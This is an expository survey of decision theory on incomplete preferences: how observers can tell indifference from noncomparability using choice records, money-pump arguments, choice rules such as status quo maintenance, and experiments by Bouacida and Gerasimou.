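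They also describe a shopper who spends $22 on each of three occasions, buying bundle A, then B, then C. Each time, the next bundle in the circle would have cost only $13, and the remaining one $25. The shopper therefore chose A over B, B over C and C over A, although no two purchases contradict each other directly. Aguiar and colleagues prove that a rule for comparing bundles two at a time can explain any record in which no pair of purchases conflicts. The rule respects "more is better" and never reverses itself on a pair, but it may be incomplete, intransitive or both. An observer who finds a circle can therefore reject a complete and transitive ranking without knowing which property has failed.

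It may even be hard to tell whether a record of choices fits any incomplete ranking. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that dropping completeness makes this test computationally hard when the observer cannot choose the menus.

### One record, two unknowns

An observer can record the output of an agent's decision strategy for each menu without a theory of how the agent thinks. Three options form only four menus with more than one option, so four observations are enough to show what a consistent agent will pick from each. If a menu is missing from the record, the observer can offer it to the agent.

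Each pick results from both the agent's evaluation and its strategy for choosing, so no menu shows the evaluation separately. An agent that judges x better than y and y better than z, and always takes the best, makes the same picks as an agent that can't compare the three and takes whichever comes first in the alphabet. To choose between these descriptions, the observer has to assume something about the strategy. One such assumption is compatibility, which rules out a person who consistently minimises their own happiness.

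Sometimes the observer can learn about the strategy by recording more than the menu and the pick. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. An observer who saw only the choice would infer a preference for that candidate, but shuffling the files would show that the person takes whichever file is on top.

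Their other example is a *satisficer*, who goes through a list and takes the first satisfactory option. If the order never changes, the satisficer's picks look like a strict ranking of the satisfactory options. If the order varies, each satisfactory option gets picked at some point, so the observer can work out which ones are satisfactory. But varying the order doesn't show whether the satisficer thinks these options equally good or simply never compares them. It also wouldn't help with an agent whose ranking L doesn't depend on how the options are presented.

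Some economists model a consumer's underlying judgements separately from the cognitive process that turns them into choices. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, an article on welfare economics, calls this approach "behavioral revealed preference". The judgements inferred from a consumer's choices then depend on the process the model assumes. Rubinstein and Salant point out that different choice procedures need different rules of inference. The familiar rule, that choosing X when Y is available means X is at least as good as Y, holds for an agent who ranks everything and takes the best. It fails for someone who can't rank X and Y or who never noticed Y.

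### Whether there is anything to identify

All this assumes that there is a judgement behind the choices, which some economists and philosophers deny. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes three things called revealed preference theory: the research programme of deriving utility functions from choices, the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices, and the claim, which Beck calls behaviourism, that preferences in economics are nothing more than patterns of choice.

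This behaviourism is narrower than the one psychologists once held. An economist who accepts it can still mean a state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white. She only denies that "prefer" has that meaning in her models. The opposing view, mentalism, holds that the preferences in economic models are real mental states. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that philosophers typically take utilities to be psychologically real.

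Gul and Pesendorfer, the best-known recent defenders of behaviourism among economists, hold that an economic theory's only content is what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, the table of 13 evaluations contains one hypothesis written in 13 ways, and it is a mistake to ask which is correct.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that behaviourism confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. The evidence available to a science also grows, as it did in physics when better instruments detected particles that had been purely theoretical. Dietrich and List see no reason for economists to ignore what people say, or physiological measurements, if these bear on preferences.

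This refutes the argument that something must be unreal because choices don't reveal it. It also makes the 13 evaluations rival hypotheses again, since evidence other than choices might favour one of them. It doesn't show that a given person has a judgement about law and music, let alone a complete ranking of careers.

#### Beliefs and causes

A long-standing objection to behaviourism is that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the agent believed. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste believing it is avocado cream. An economist who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict her later food choices badly.

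Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point about belief but not the conclusion. Thoma argues that the economist should describe the options as the agent sees them, which brings in some psychology, but can still treat the preference between them as a pattern of choice. According to Beck, Thoma proposes including a perceived feature in the description whenever its presence or absence would change what the agent chooses. Beck objects that these are just the features the agent's motives respond to, so the economist is using information about motives without calling it that.

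The objection seems too strong. An economist who knows what Sam believes can find out whether a feature matters by comparing her choices with and without it, and needn't know why it matters. But Thoma's concession means that the record of choices was never purely behavioural, because recording that the agent picked x from {x, y} requires first deciding what the agent took x and y to be.

The other standard objection is that revealed preferences can't explain choices. If preferring falafel just is choosing falafel, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, a hypothesis explains by bringing many facts under a few patterns. The ranking x, y, z does this for the agent's four picks, since it yields all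 of them. It would do so equally well if the agent had never judged x better than y, so its explanatory success doesn't show whether the agent's evaluation has gaps.

Beck also considers whether one choice could cause another. Economists often assume that someone who chooses coffee over tea will also choose a coin flip that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. To test whether the first choice causes the second, we would have to change the first and leave everything else alone, for example by pushing her hand towards the tea. Whatever made her reach for the coffee would be unaffected and would still lead her to take the coin flip for coffee. Beck concludes that the two choices have a common cause inside the person, and that this is what economists mean when they explain choices by preferences.

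That is a good argument that something lies behind the choices, but it doesn't show what. The common cause of a person's choices includes her decision strategy as well as her evaluation, so a fixed habit of favouring coffee would link the two choices as firmly as a judgement that coffee is better.

#### Preferences finer than thoughts

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that mentalists ask too much of people. Someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Both choices fit a consistent preference only if the options are described in fine detail, such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". Thoma doubts that people form judgements about options like these, rather than just wanting coffee on the first morning.

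A behavioural reading avoids the difficulty because it applies to anyone who chooses consistently, however they make their choices. Researchers have applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology of choice presumably differs from ours. Hausman takes preferences to be comparative evaluations that weigh every relevant consideration. He replies that a person's choices are no more finely described than her desires. If she drinks coffee one day and tea the next, an economist who turns this into a stable ranking of detailed options is idealising, whichever view of preference is correct.

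Thoma's argument matters for identification even if Hausman is right about idealisation. Someone who has never formed a judgement about two finely described options has a gap, in the sense used here, but she still picks one. If Thoma is right about how people decide, gaps are common in everyday life and not confined to hard cases such as law and music.

On Thoma's account, a satisfying explanation of what someone does comes from inferring broader attitudes, such as a liking for coffee, from the pattern of their preferences. The identification problem then returns at the step from the pattern to the attitudes. The extension argument applies there too, because a person whose attitudes leave a choice open can settle it by habit and produce the same pattern as someone whose attitudes decide it.

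Christopher Clarke, another recent defender, treats "preference" in economics as a technical term. As Beck reports the view, saying that someone prefers X to Y means only that she would choose X in some circumstances where Y is available. Clarke adds that everyday notions such as desire are too vague to define a mental state by its effects. For example, it is unclear what a desire that "the government" should do more about climate change would cause a person to do. If economists adopt this usage, choosing A over B establishes a preference for A by definition. Whether the person thought A was better remains a separate question from what she prefers.

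#### What each view implies for the problem

A strict behaviourist has no identification problem but can no longer ask some questions. On this view, indifference and noncomparability are the same thing when they lead to the same choices. The planner in the first section left the status quo in place because one person had happened to pick it. The behaviourist would see no error in this, since that person's preference consisted only of the pick.

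Some welfare economists deliberately work from choices. Bernheim and Rangel, for example, propose a framework that defines welfare in terms of choice, without assuming that people have underlying objectives. Any criterion that uses only choices must evaluate two agents with the same choice function identically. It therefore assigns the same stake in getting x to someone who ranks x over y and someone who takes x merely out of habit. This may be acceptable if the planner cannot tell the two apart, but it is harder to accept if the planner could ask them.

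For a mentalist like Hausman, choices still do not fix the evaluation behind them. A person can weigh everything she considers relevant to two careers, one of them law, and still not rank them. Even if she habitually chooses law, that habit is not one of the considerations she weighed, so it does not establish a ranking.

Functionalists, among them Dietrich and List, also count preferences as mental states, but define them by their causal role instead of by what they are made of. Whether they should accept gaps in preferences depends on how much they include in that role. Beck suggests reading Hausman's evaluations as whatever process selects between two options by taking all the relevant factors into account. If the role involves only selecting, the ranking L fills it, and an agent that picks by L has complete preferences. Guala (2019) takes a position between behaviourism and mentalism,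 treating preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. A judgement that x is better and a habit of taking x could then each cause the same disposition.

A functionalist who includes more in the role can distinguish the two. Beck borrows an example from Guala in which neither Tony nor Vince contributes to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to contribute and is sorry that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't contribute even if everyone else did. Their choices are the same, but Tony's regret is evidence that he would contribute if he expected others to. A person who took the law job out of habit might likewise differ from one who made the same choice because she judged it better. The first might hesitate, ask for more time, or say that she cannot rank the two careers.

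## Randomising or selecting when there is no preference

An agent that has no preference between two options can randomise or select without breaking compatibility. It *randomises* if it flips a coin, or does something equivalent, each time it faces the pair. It *selects* if it picks one option outright, although its evaluation doesn't favour that option.

If a person with a steady evaluation picks law over the orchestra one day and the orchestra over law the next, an observer who assumes compatibility can conclude that she judges neither career strictly better. If she selects law every time, the observer can't rule out that she prefers it. Observers can therefore learn more from agents that randomise whenever they have no preference, but an agent with gaps in its evaluation has a reason not to randomise.

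### What coin flips can cost

Danan shows that randomising, which many people regard as the natural way to settle any choice without a preference, can be worse than deliberately selecting an option when the options are noncomparable. An agent that systematically randomises between noncomparable options may go through a chain of decisions that loses it money, and it can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of them. When the options are equally good, randomising is no worse than selecting.

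In a made-up example, the person choosing a career already holds A+, the law job with a $100 bonus. Someone offers to swap it for B, the orchestra seat. She can't compare the two, so she flips a fair coin. If she ends up with B, someone offers to swap it for A, the law job without the bonus. She can't compare those either, so she flips again.

- Half the time she keeps A+ at the first flip. She would then refuse A, which is worse.
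- A quarter of the time she swaps once and ends with B.
- A quarter of the time she swaps twice and ends with A, which she judges worse than the A+ she began with.

In the last case she has lost $100 for nothing, although she never accepted anything she judged worse than what she was holding.

A patient trader can turn this one chance in four into a near certainty. Suppose the law job's bonus starts at $1,000, and she can't compare the orchestra seat with the law job at any bonus from zero to $1,000. The trader offers the orchestra seat until she takes it, then the law job with $100 less until she takes that, and so on. She flips a coin at each offer, so each swap takes two offers on average. Each $100 takes two swaps, so the whole bonus is gone after an average of 40 offers.

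The pump works because "no worse than" doesn't carry over from one step to the next. B is no worse than A+, and A is no worse than B, but A is worse than A+. If the evaluation is transitive, "at least as good as" does carry over, so an agent that flips a coin only between equally good options always ends with something at least as good as what it started with. If the person judged A+ and B equally good, she would judge B better than A and refuse the second swap.

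An agent with no gaps in its preferences can also suffer such losses. The agent that registers only differences of more than one unit ranks every pair, but its coin flips can lead it from an option worth 1.1 to one worth 0.6 and then to one worth 0. We therefore can't tell from a loss, or from a circle of choices, whether completeness or transitivity has failed.

### Rules that prevent the loss

Selection protects an agent only if her selections are consistent with one another. Someone who always takes B over A+ and A over B ends with A every time, which is worse than flipping coins. She is safe if she selects by one fixed ranking that agrees with all her strict judgements. Each swap then moves her up the ranking, so she can't end with anything she judges worse than an option she gave up. She keeps A+ if her ranking puts law first, or moves to B and stays there if it puts the orchestra first.

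This requires her to settle every gap in advance, or at least to remember how she settled it last time. A different rule lets her keep flipping coins, as long as she never takes an option strictly worse than one she has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, she refuses A because it is worse than the A+ she gave up. She ends up with A+ or B, each half the time.

To follow this rule, she must remember the options she has turned down, except any that are worse than another option she has turned down. In a series of swaps, the rule always leaves her a permitted choice, because if the thing she holds is not worse than anything she has turned down, then anything better than it isn't either.

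Another rule is to keep what she has unless the alternative is strictly better. Economists call this status quo maintenance, and it requires no memory beyond knowing what she now has. Her choices under this rule can look irrational because they can form a cycle. If she holds A and is offered B, she keeps A. If she holds B and is offered A+, she keeps B. But if she holds A and is offered A+, she swaps. She has then chosen A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A.

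Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that an agent with an incomplete but transitive evaluation can rationally choose in this way. The circle does the agent no harm because every swap it accepts is an improvement, and when strict judgements are transitive, a series of improvements is an improvement overall. The agent also can't end with something worse than an option it refused. If it refused X while holding H, then X was not better than H, so X can't be better than anything the agent later swapped H for.

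The person who accepts whichever of her offers arrived first makes the same three picks, but they can leave her worse off. She takes B over A+ even when she is holding A+, and then takes A over B, so she loses the bonus. An observer has to record what the agent held before each choice to tell whether such a cycle is harmful.

Nishimura and Ok (2018) build this separation into their description of the agent by using two relations. The first covers the easy comparisons and is transitive but may be incomplete. The second also covers the hard comparisons, so it is complete, but it may be intransitive. If A, B and A+ are the only offers in the job example, the first relation contains only A+ over A. The second also records that she would take either option from {A, B} and either from {B, A+}, which makes it intransitive. This intransitivity is not evidence of confusion in the first relation.

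| Rule | Result after offers of B, then A, to someone holding A+ | What she must keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin over every gap | A+ half the time, B a quarter, A a quarter | Nothing |
| Select by a fixed ranking | Always A+ or always B | The ranking |
| Flip, but take nothing worse than a past refusal | A+ half the time, B half the time | The options she has turned down |
| Keep what she has unless the offer is better | Always A+ | What she holds |

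Status quo maintenance can make an agent miss improvements that it can reach only by first accepting an option it can't compare with what it has. A reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay on incomplete preferences, discusses an example with pizza. An agent has a mushroom pizza and prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but can't compare anchovy with either. It can swap mushroom for anchovy, and only then anchovy for pepperoni. If it maintains the status quo, it keeps the mushroom pizza, even though two swaps would have got it pepperoni.

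A coin-flipper also keeps the mushroom pizza half the time. According to the reply, an agent can avoid this by following the Caprice Rule. If the agent knows that the second swap is coming, it makes at least the first one, and so ends with anchovy or pepperoni. In other situations it may still choose at random between anchovy and either of the others, so its preferences remain incomplete. To follow the rule here, the agent has to know about future offers as well as remember past ones.

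### What the observer loses

As an agent makes itself safer, its choices may reveal less about the gaps in its preferences. If it selects by a fixed ranking, its choices reveal nothing about these gaps, because it chooses as if that ranking were its evaluation.

Remembering refusals can also make incomplete preferences look complete, though less obviously, since an agent that follows this rule still flips coins. Suppose the observer starts watching after the agent has given up A+ for B. Whenever someone offers her a swap between A+ and B, she will decide by coin flip, but she will never take A over either. An agent that judged A+ and B equally good, and A worse than both, would do the same. Taking $100 off the law job seems to break a tie, so the small-improvement test wrongly indicates indifference. Offering A for B to an agent who follows the same rule but has never had A+ would reveal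 the gap in her preferences, because she would sometimes accept.

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, finds that one-shot choices can never distinguish indifference from noncomparability, but that sequences of trades can. An agent that trades between options it has not ranked may end up with an inferior outcome, which never happens when it is indifferent between the options.

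Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, turns this into a test. An agent is indifferent between two options if every option better than one is also better than the other, and every option worse than one is also worse than the other. Equivalently, swapping one for the other never turns a harmless series of trades into a harmful one.

The job offers fail the test. Trading A+ for B is harmless, because B is not worse than A+. Then trading B for A makes the series harmful, because it ends with A, which is worse than A+. This could not happen if the same options were better than A and better than B, because A+ would then be better than B and the first trade would already be harmful.

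Mandler's definition starts from the agent's strict judgements, which an observer of choices doesn't have. It also classifies trades by the harm they could do, but a careful agent avoids completing the harmful ones. An observer who waits for a loss as evidence of a gap in the agent's preferences will therefore find gaps only in careless agents.

An observer can learn more from status quo maintenance, provided the observer can decide what the agent starts with. A person who keeps A when offered B, keeps B when offered A, and keeps B when offered A+ is not treating the careers as equally good. She may have no preference between them, or she may value whatever she already has for its own sake. *Choices without preferences* extends its explanation of the endowment effect to status quo maintenance and to the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because of what they have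 already put into it. The person who refuses A because she once gave up A+ behaves similarly, since an offer she can no longer have affects her choice.

### Whether the loss shows irrationality

If rationality required a complete evaluation, an observer who could assume the agent was rational could rule out gaps in its evaluation. The best-known theorems about expected utility don't establish that rationality requires completeness. EJT, a philosopher who writes under those initials, points out that these theorems show which axioms an agent's preferences must satisfy for the agent to count as maximising expected utility, and that they don't address exploitation. An argument that agents need complete preferences to avoid exploitation therefore requires a money pump.

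The two-step pump is weak, because an agent that looks ahead can refuse the first swap. If the person with A+ knows that she will be offered A in exchange for B, she can see that swapping A+ for B might leave her with something worse than A+ and can't leave her with anything better. Defenders of completeness answer with a longer series of offers that exploits this caution.

Suppose she holds the law job with a $200 bonus, and can't compare the two careers at any of the bonuses below. She knows that she will get up to four offers, and that accepting one ends the series:

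1. the law job with $100;
2. the law job with no bonus;
3. the orchestra seat with $100;
4. the orchestra seat with no bonus.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the law job with $200. She reasons backwards from the last offer. She might accept or refuse the fourth. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with the orchestra seat and no bonus, and could not get her anything better than the orchestra seat with $100, so she would accept it. At the second, she would be choosing between the law job with no bonus and the orchestra seat with $100, and might take either. Refusing the first could therefore leave her with the law job and no bonus, and she expects nothing better than the law job with $100. She accepts the first offer and ends up with the same job and $100 less than if she had refused all four.

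This is a better argument than the two-step pump, because the loss doesn't depend on luck. But it assumes that only the options still ahead of her affect what it is rational to choose. EJT thinks this assumption, which money-pump arguments rely on, is probably false. If she refuses anything worse than an option she has already turned down, she won't take the orchestra seat or the law job without a bonus after refusing the same job with $100. She therefore has no reason to fear the later offers, and can turn down the first.

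An agent that knows it will select by a fixed ranking also escapes. Defenders of completeness can reply that this agent has conceded their point, because it has to choose as if its preferences were complete. They are right about behavioural preference, but the agent's evaluation still has the same gaps, and the planner weighing two social alternatives needs to know about them.

Defenders also ask why a refused offer should matter once it has gone. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* agrees with them that it shouldn't, but draws the opposite conclusion about the loss. The paper starts from three plausible principles:

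- It is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will end in something worse than one could have had than to make a series that won't.
- If one series of choices is more rational than another, some individual choice in it must be more rational too.
- Where only the value of the options matters, one choice is more rational than another only if the options now available differ in a way that favours it.

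Suppose a drinker can't compare coffee with tea, even when one of them is slightly better than usual. In one case, she passes up an excellent coffee for an ordinary tea, and can then swap the tea for an ordinary coffee. By the first two principles, keeping the tea is more rational. In the other case, she passes up an excellent tea for an ordinary coffee, and can then swap the coffee for an ordinary tea. By the same principles, keeping the coffee is more rational. But her final choice in both cases is between the same ordinary coffee and the same ordinary tea, so the third principle requires the same drink to be the more rational choice in both, and one of the three principles must be rejected.

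The paper rejects the first. It argues that rejecting the third would mean endorsing the sunk cost fallacy. Someone who has half built a canal should weigh only the future costs and benefits of finishing it, as if the half-built canal were a natural feature of the landscape. Likewise, the excellent coffee is gone, and missing it is no reason to prefer the tea now. The paper concludes that an agent with noncomparable options can money-pump itself without being any less rational than one that doesn't.

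To make this less surprising, the paper compares the agent to two people with the same evaluation. The first picks coffee or tea for them both, and the second then keeps it or swaps it for a slightly worse version of the other drink. If the second swaps, they end up with a worse drink than they could have had, yet neither could have got them a better one by changing only their own choice. But two such people could agree beforehand that the second will never swap. A single person can make that plan without consulting anybody, and she loses nothing by it.

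The paper allows her to make it. An agent may use past refusals to settle a choice between noncomparable options, just as it may use a coin, but rationality doesn't require it to. If that is right, two people with the same incomplete evaluation can be equally rational even though one's choices include an avoidable loss and the other's look as if they came from a complete ranking. An observer who assumes both are rational still doesn't know which strategy either of them uses.

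## Telling indifference from noncomparability when every acceptable option is reported

An observer learns much more from an agent that reports every option it would accept than from one that just picks an option. Suppose a person with offers from a law firm and an orchestra says she would accept either. Her report doesn't depend on whether she would choose between them by habit, by a coin toss or by the order in which the offers arrived. But it also doesn't show whether she thinks the jobs are equally good or can't compare them, because she would accept either job in both cases.

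Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that an agent's reports from other menus can distinguish indifference from noncomparability. They were challenging a common belief among economists that the preferences a person reveals by choosing must be complete.

### The weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority

Their change is easy to see from an equivalent statement of Samuelson's weak axiom. Suppose Y is on a menu, and the agent has at some time chosen Y when at least one of the options it chooses from this menu was available. The axiom then requires the agent to choose Y from this menu too.

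Eliaz and Ok's *weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority* requires more evidence. The agent must choose Y from a menu if, for every option X it chooses there, it has chosen Y from some menu containing X. In symbols, if Y is in a menu S, and for each X in C(S) there is a menu T with X in T and Y in C(T), then Y is in C(S). The menu T can differ for each X.

An agent that chooses Y when X is available shows that it does not consider Y inferior to X. If its evaluation is complete, Y is at least as good as X, and if X is among the best options on the present menu, so is Y. If its evaluation is incomplete, Y may be noncomparable with X, and another option on the menu may still be better than Y. The observer therefore has to check Y against all the chosen options.

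Suppose the observer knows the agent's choices from every menu of a finite set of options. The axiom then holds exactly when there is a reflexive and transitive relation, complete or not, under which the agent chooses the undominated options from every menu. The proof defines X P Y to mean that the agent never chooses Y when X is available.

1. If the agent rejects Y from a menu, some option X that it chooses there satisfies X P Y. Otherwise the agent would have chosen Y in the presence of each chosen option, and the axiom would require it to choose Y here.
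2. If the agent chooses Y from a menu, nothing on that menu beats Y by P, since the agent has just chosen Y with all those options available. The chosen options are therefore exactly the undominated ones.
3. P is transitive. Suppose X P Y and Y P Z. From {X, Y, Z} the agent can't choose Y, because X is there, or Z, because Y is there, so it chooses only X. If it had ever chosen Z in the presence of X, the axiom would require it to choose Z here as well. It therefore never has, which means X P Z.

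For the other direction, suppose the agent always chooses the undominated options under a transitive relation. If it rejects Y, some option on the menu beats Y. Another option may beat that one, and so on, but on a finite menu this chain ends at an option X that the agent chooses. By transitivity, X beats Y, so the agent never chooses Y when X is available, and the axiom doesn't require the agent to choose Y from this menu.

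Lombardi (2007) uses the first two steps as a definition. A choice is "weak justified" if no available option dominates a chosen one and each rejected option is dominated by a chosen one. The second condition is useful to an observer because the option that dominates a rejected one can always be found among those the agent accepted.

### The job offers again

Suppose again that the person judges A+, the law job with the bonus, better than A, and can't compare either with B. The table lists everything she accepts from each menu, next to the reports of someone who finds A and B equally good.

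| Menu | Cannot compare the careers | Finds A and B equally good |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A, B | A, B |
| {A, A+} | A+ | A+ |
| {B, A+} | B, A+ | A+ |
| {A, B, A+} | B, A+ | A+ |

The first person satisfies Sen's alpha, because she accepts B and A+ from the full menu and from every smaller menu that contains them. She violates beta, because she accepts both A and B when they are the only offers, but accepts B and rejects A when A+ is added. This also violates the weak axiom. She still satisfies the axiom of non-inferiority, because she chooses B and A+ from the full menu, and she has accepted A when B was available but never when A+ was.

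When A+ is available, she no longer reports A as acceptable, but she still reports B. If her evaluation is transitive, equally good options must compare the same way with every third option, so A and B must be noncomparable for her rather than equally good.

Two options may not be equally good even if she always accepts or rejects them together when both are on the menu. She accepts both A+ and B from each of the two menus that contain them, and the observer can tell that they differ in value only by comparing each with A, since A+ beats A, whereas B doesn't. The test therefore has to include third options that are worse than one of the pair as well as those that are better.

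The assumption of transitivity matters here, as it did in the small-improvement test. The agent that registers only differences of more than one unit would make the same four reports, even though its evaluation is complete. Van Hees and colleagues suggest that such a pattern is a problem for rational choice only if the underlying evaluation is complete.

An evaluation may also be neither complete nor transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, finds departures from completeness and transitivity together in its data. It notes that theorists usually drop only one of the two assumptions, and that nobody has yet tested a model that allows both incompleteness and circles of strict judgements. The axiom of non-inferiority cannot accommodate such an agent, because if three options beat one another in a circle, every option on a menu of those three is dominated.

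### Why a tie is harder to establish than a gap

The test can rule out indifference between two options but can't establish it, because replacing every indifference with noncomparability leaves the same options undominated. Gerasimou (2026) studies ways to distinguish the two and recognises this limit in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*.

Eliaz and Ok avoid the ambiguity by considering only *regular* evaluations. An evaluation is regular if, for any two noncomparable options, some third option separates them by being strictly better or worse than one and noncomparable with the other. In the job example, A+ separates A from B, and A separates A+ from B. If no third option separates two unranked options, they must be equally good under a regular evaluation, as they are under Mandler's definition of indifference.

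With three options, there are 29 transitive evaluations, but they produce only 19 different records of acceptable options.

- Twelve of these records fit just one evaluation. They are the records of someone who ranks all three options strictly, or who ranks one pair and can't compare the third option with either.
- Six records fit two evaluations each. In these, one option is better than both of the others or worse than both, and the other two may be tied or noncomparable.
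- The remaining record, in which the agent accepts everything from every menu, fits five evaluations.

Requiring regularity leaves exactly one candidate in each case. An observer who saw only one pick from each menu and assumed compatibility and transitivity was left with 13 candidates.

Ribeiro and Riella's *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that requiring the evaluation to be regular does not further restrict which choice functions can be rationalised. If some transitive evaluation makes the chosen options undominated, a regular one does too. The observer can construct it by declaring the two options in a noncomparable pair equally good whenever no third option separates them, which changes no strict judgement and hence no choice.

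This is convenient for a theorist who wants one relation to represent each choice function, but it means that an observer who wants to know the agent's actual evaluation could never find evidence against regularity in a record of acceptable options. For example, someone who is offered only three very different paintings, and can't compare any of them, will accept every painting on any menu, but the regular evaluation that matches these choices ranks all three as equally good.

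The remedy is to add options to the menus. If the observer adds a slightly better version of one painting, and the person rejects the old version but still accepts the other two paintings, the old version no longer appears tied with them. The planner in the earlier example must likewise assume regularity to conclude from such reports that the second person is indifferent. That conclusion becomes more believable as the observer tries more third options and none of them separates the original two.

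A regular evaluation needs at least four options to contain both a tie and a noncomparable pair. Suppose the person is also offered A′, the same law job at an identical firm across the street. A and A′ compare the same way with every other option, while A+ compares differently with each of them than with the orchestra seat. Gerasimou counts 85 incomplete evaluations of four options that contain a tie, of which 54 are regular. With six options, about 80% of such evaluations are regular.

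### Paying people to keep more than one option

All this assumes that people report everything they would accept. But someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to name both, since she gets something equally good by naming just one.

Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, illustrates why missing such ties matters with an island that has one pizza maker. Half the islanders like vegetarian and four-cheese pizza equally, and ham less. The other half like ham and four-cheese equally, and vegetarian less. The pizza maker wants to bake only one kind, and four-cheese would suit everyone. But if he keeps whichever kind sells best, the outcome depends on how the islanders break their ties. He will drop four-cheese if enough of the first group happen to order vegetarian.

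Bouacida's pay-for-certainty method lets a person keep as many of the options on a menu as they like. The person then receives one of the kept options at random, plus a small bonus proportional to the share of the menu they kept. If the full bonus is one cent, keeping two options out of four earns half a cent. A person who is indifferent between two options therefore does better by keeping both than by keeping only one.

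The bonus can also tempt people to keep an option that they consider slightly worse. Reports with a bonus may therefore include too many options, and reports without one may include too few. Bouacida collects both. If the two reports match for a given menu, they identify the acceptable set. If the unpaid report contains only some of the options in the paid one, the acceptable set includes everything in the unpaid report and nothing outside the paid one.

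In the experiment, 214 people chose between four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and a memory task. They faced all 11 menus of at least two tasks, once without a bonus and once with a one-cent bonus. Some also had to choose exactly one task from each menu, for comparison. The reports with and without the bonus agreed on every menu for 18% of the participants and bracketed the acceptable sets for another 40%. For most of the rest, bracketing failed on only one or two menus, perhaps through error.

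Participants kept more than one task in 54% of choices, and only 15% always kept a single task when there was no bonus. Before choosing, some participants read a sentence about each task, others watched a video, and a third group practised the tasks. Those with more information revealed strict preferences more often, but ties remained common even among people who had practised.

Among people whose acceptable sets Bouacida could fully identify, 97% satisfied the weak axiom. Among those with bracketed sets, 92% had at least one candidate that satisfied it. These people's paid and unpaid reports fitted together, so they were probably more consistent than the rest to begin with. When everyone's reports with the one-cent bonus are included, only 40% of people satisfied the weak axiom, compared with 57% when they had to pick a single task.

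Allowing for incomplete evaluations, as the axiom of non-inferiority does, explained no more of the reports, even though people with incomplete evaluations break the weak axiom in just the way the job-seeker does. Allowing for people who notice only large enough differences explained hardly any more. But 96% of the reports fit a complete and transitive ranking combined with a standard of acceptance that changes from menu to menu. A person with such a standard may accept the second-best task from a menu of three but reject it when the only other task is the best one.

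This is evidence against widespread gaps, but it is weaker than it looks, because the bonus gives people a good reason to report ties but perhaps not gaps. Suppose someone can't compare addition with copying. She may also be unable to compare addition with a random draw between the two, even when the draw comes with a bonus of a fraction of a cent. She can then choose addition alone without acting against her evaluation, and she will look like someone who prefers it.

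### Charging people for changing their minds

Gerasimou's experiment, published in *Games and Economic Behavior*, uses a penalty instead of Bouacida's bonus. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. Participants in St Andrews saw all 50 possible menus of two, three or four pairs and could tick more than one pair on each.

At the end, the experimenter drew one of the participant's menus at random and the participant made a final choice from it. Participants received the option they chose, plus £2.40 in cash if they had ticked it earlier or £1.20 if they had not. Anyone who had ticked the entire menu instead got a random option from it and £2.40.

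Someone who can't decide between two options has a reason to tick both, because if she ticks only one, she might favour the other by the end and lose £1.20. Someone with a clear favourite has a reason not to tick the whole menu, since a random draw could give her something worse. The incentives are weaker in other cases. An indifferent person loses nothing by ticking just one option, and a person who ticks an inferior option along with a good one loses only the time it takes, provided she leaves at least one option unticked.

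After nine exclusions, the sample had 138 participants who had to tick something on every menu and 135 who could instead postpone a choice at a small cost. Gerasimou compared each person's ticks with the predictions of three models.

The measure of fit extends the *Houtman-Maks score*, the smallest number of observed choices that must be dropped for a model to fit the rest. When people can tick several options, a choice can partly match the model's prediction. If the model predicts {a, b} and the person ticks only a, counting the whole choice as an error would be too harsh. Gerasimou therefore divides the number of options the two sets share by the number that appear in either, and subtracts the result from one. Ticking only a then counts as half an error, and ticking only c counts as a full error.

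A computer tries every evaluation to find the one with the lowest total. Six options have 209,527 transitive evaluations, of which 4,683 are complete. Gerasimou counts a model as explaining a person's behaviour if the total is five or less over the 50 menus. Chance is very unlikely to produce a total that low. Among 10,000 simulated participants who ticked at random and could not postpone, the lowest total under either of the first two models below was almost 14.

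| Best-fitting model | Had to choose (138 people) | Could postpone (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evaluation, ticks the best options | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) |
| Incomplete evaluation, ticks the undominated options | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) |
| Incomplete evaluation, ticks only when some option is best | 0 | 37 (27%) |
| None of the three | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) |

Across both groups, the models explain about 55% of participants, with 33% best explained by a complete evaluation and 22% by an incomplete one. Most of the 22% are best explained by the third model, which depends on being able to postpone. The second model, Eliaz and Ok's, best explains 23 of 273 people.

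For 16 of those 23, the best-fitting evaluation was regular and contained both ties and gaps. Gerasimou describes these cases as the first empirical evidence of the theory's predicted distinction between indifference and indecisiveness. The ties are less certain than the gaps, for the reason given earlier. Gerasimou draws one participant's evaluation both with and without ties because the two versions imply the same choices.

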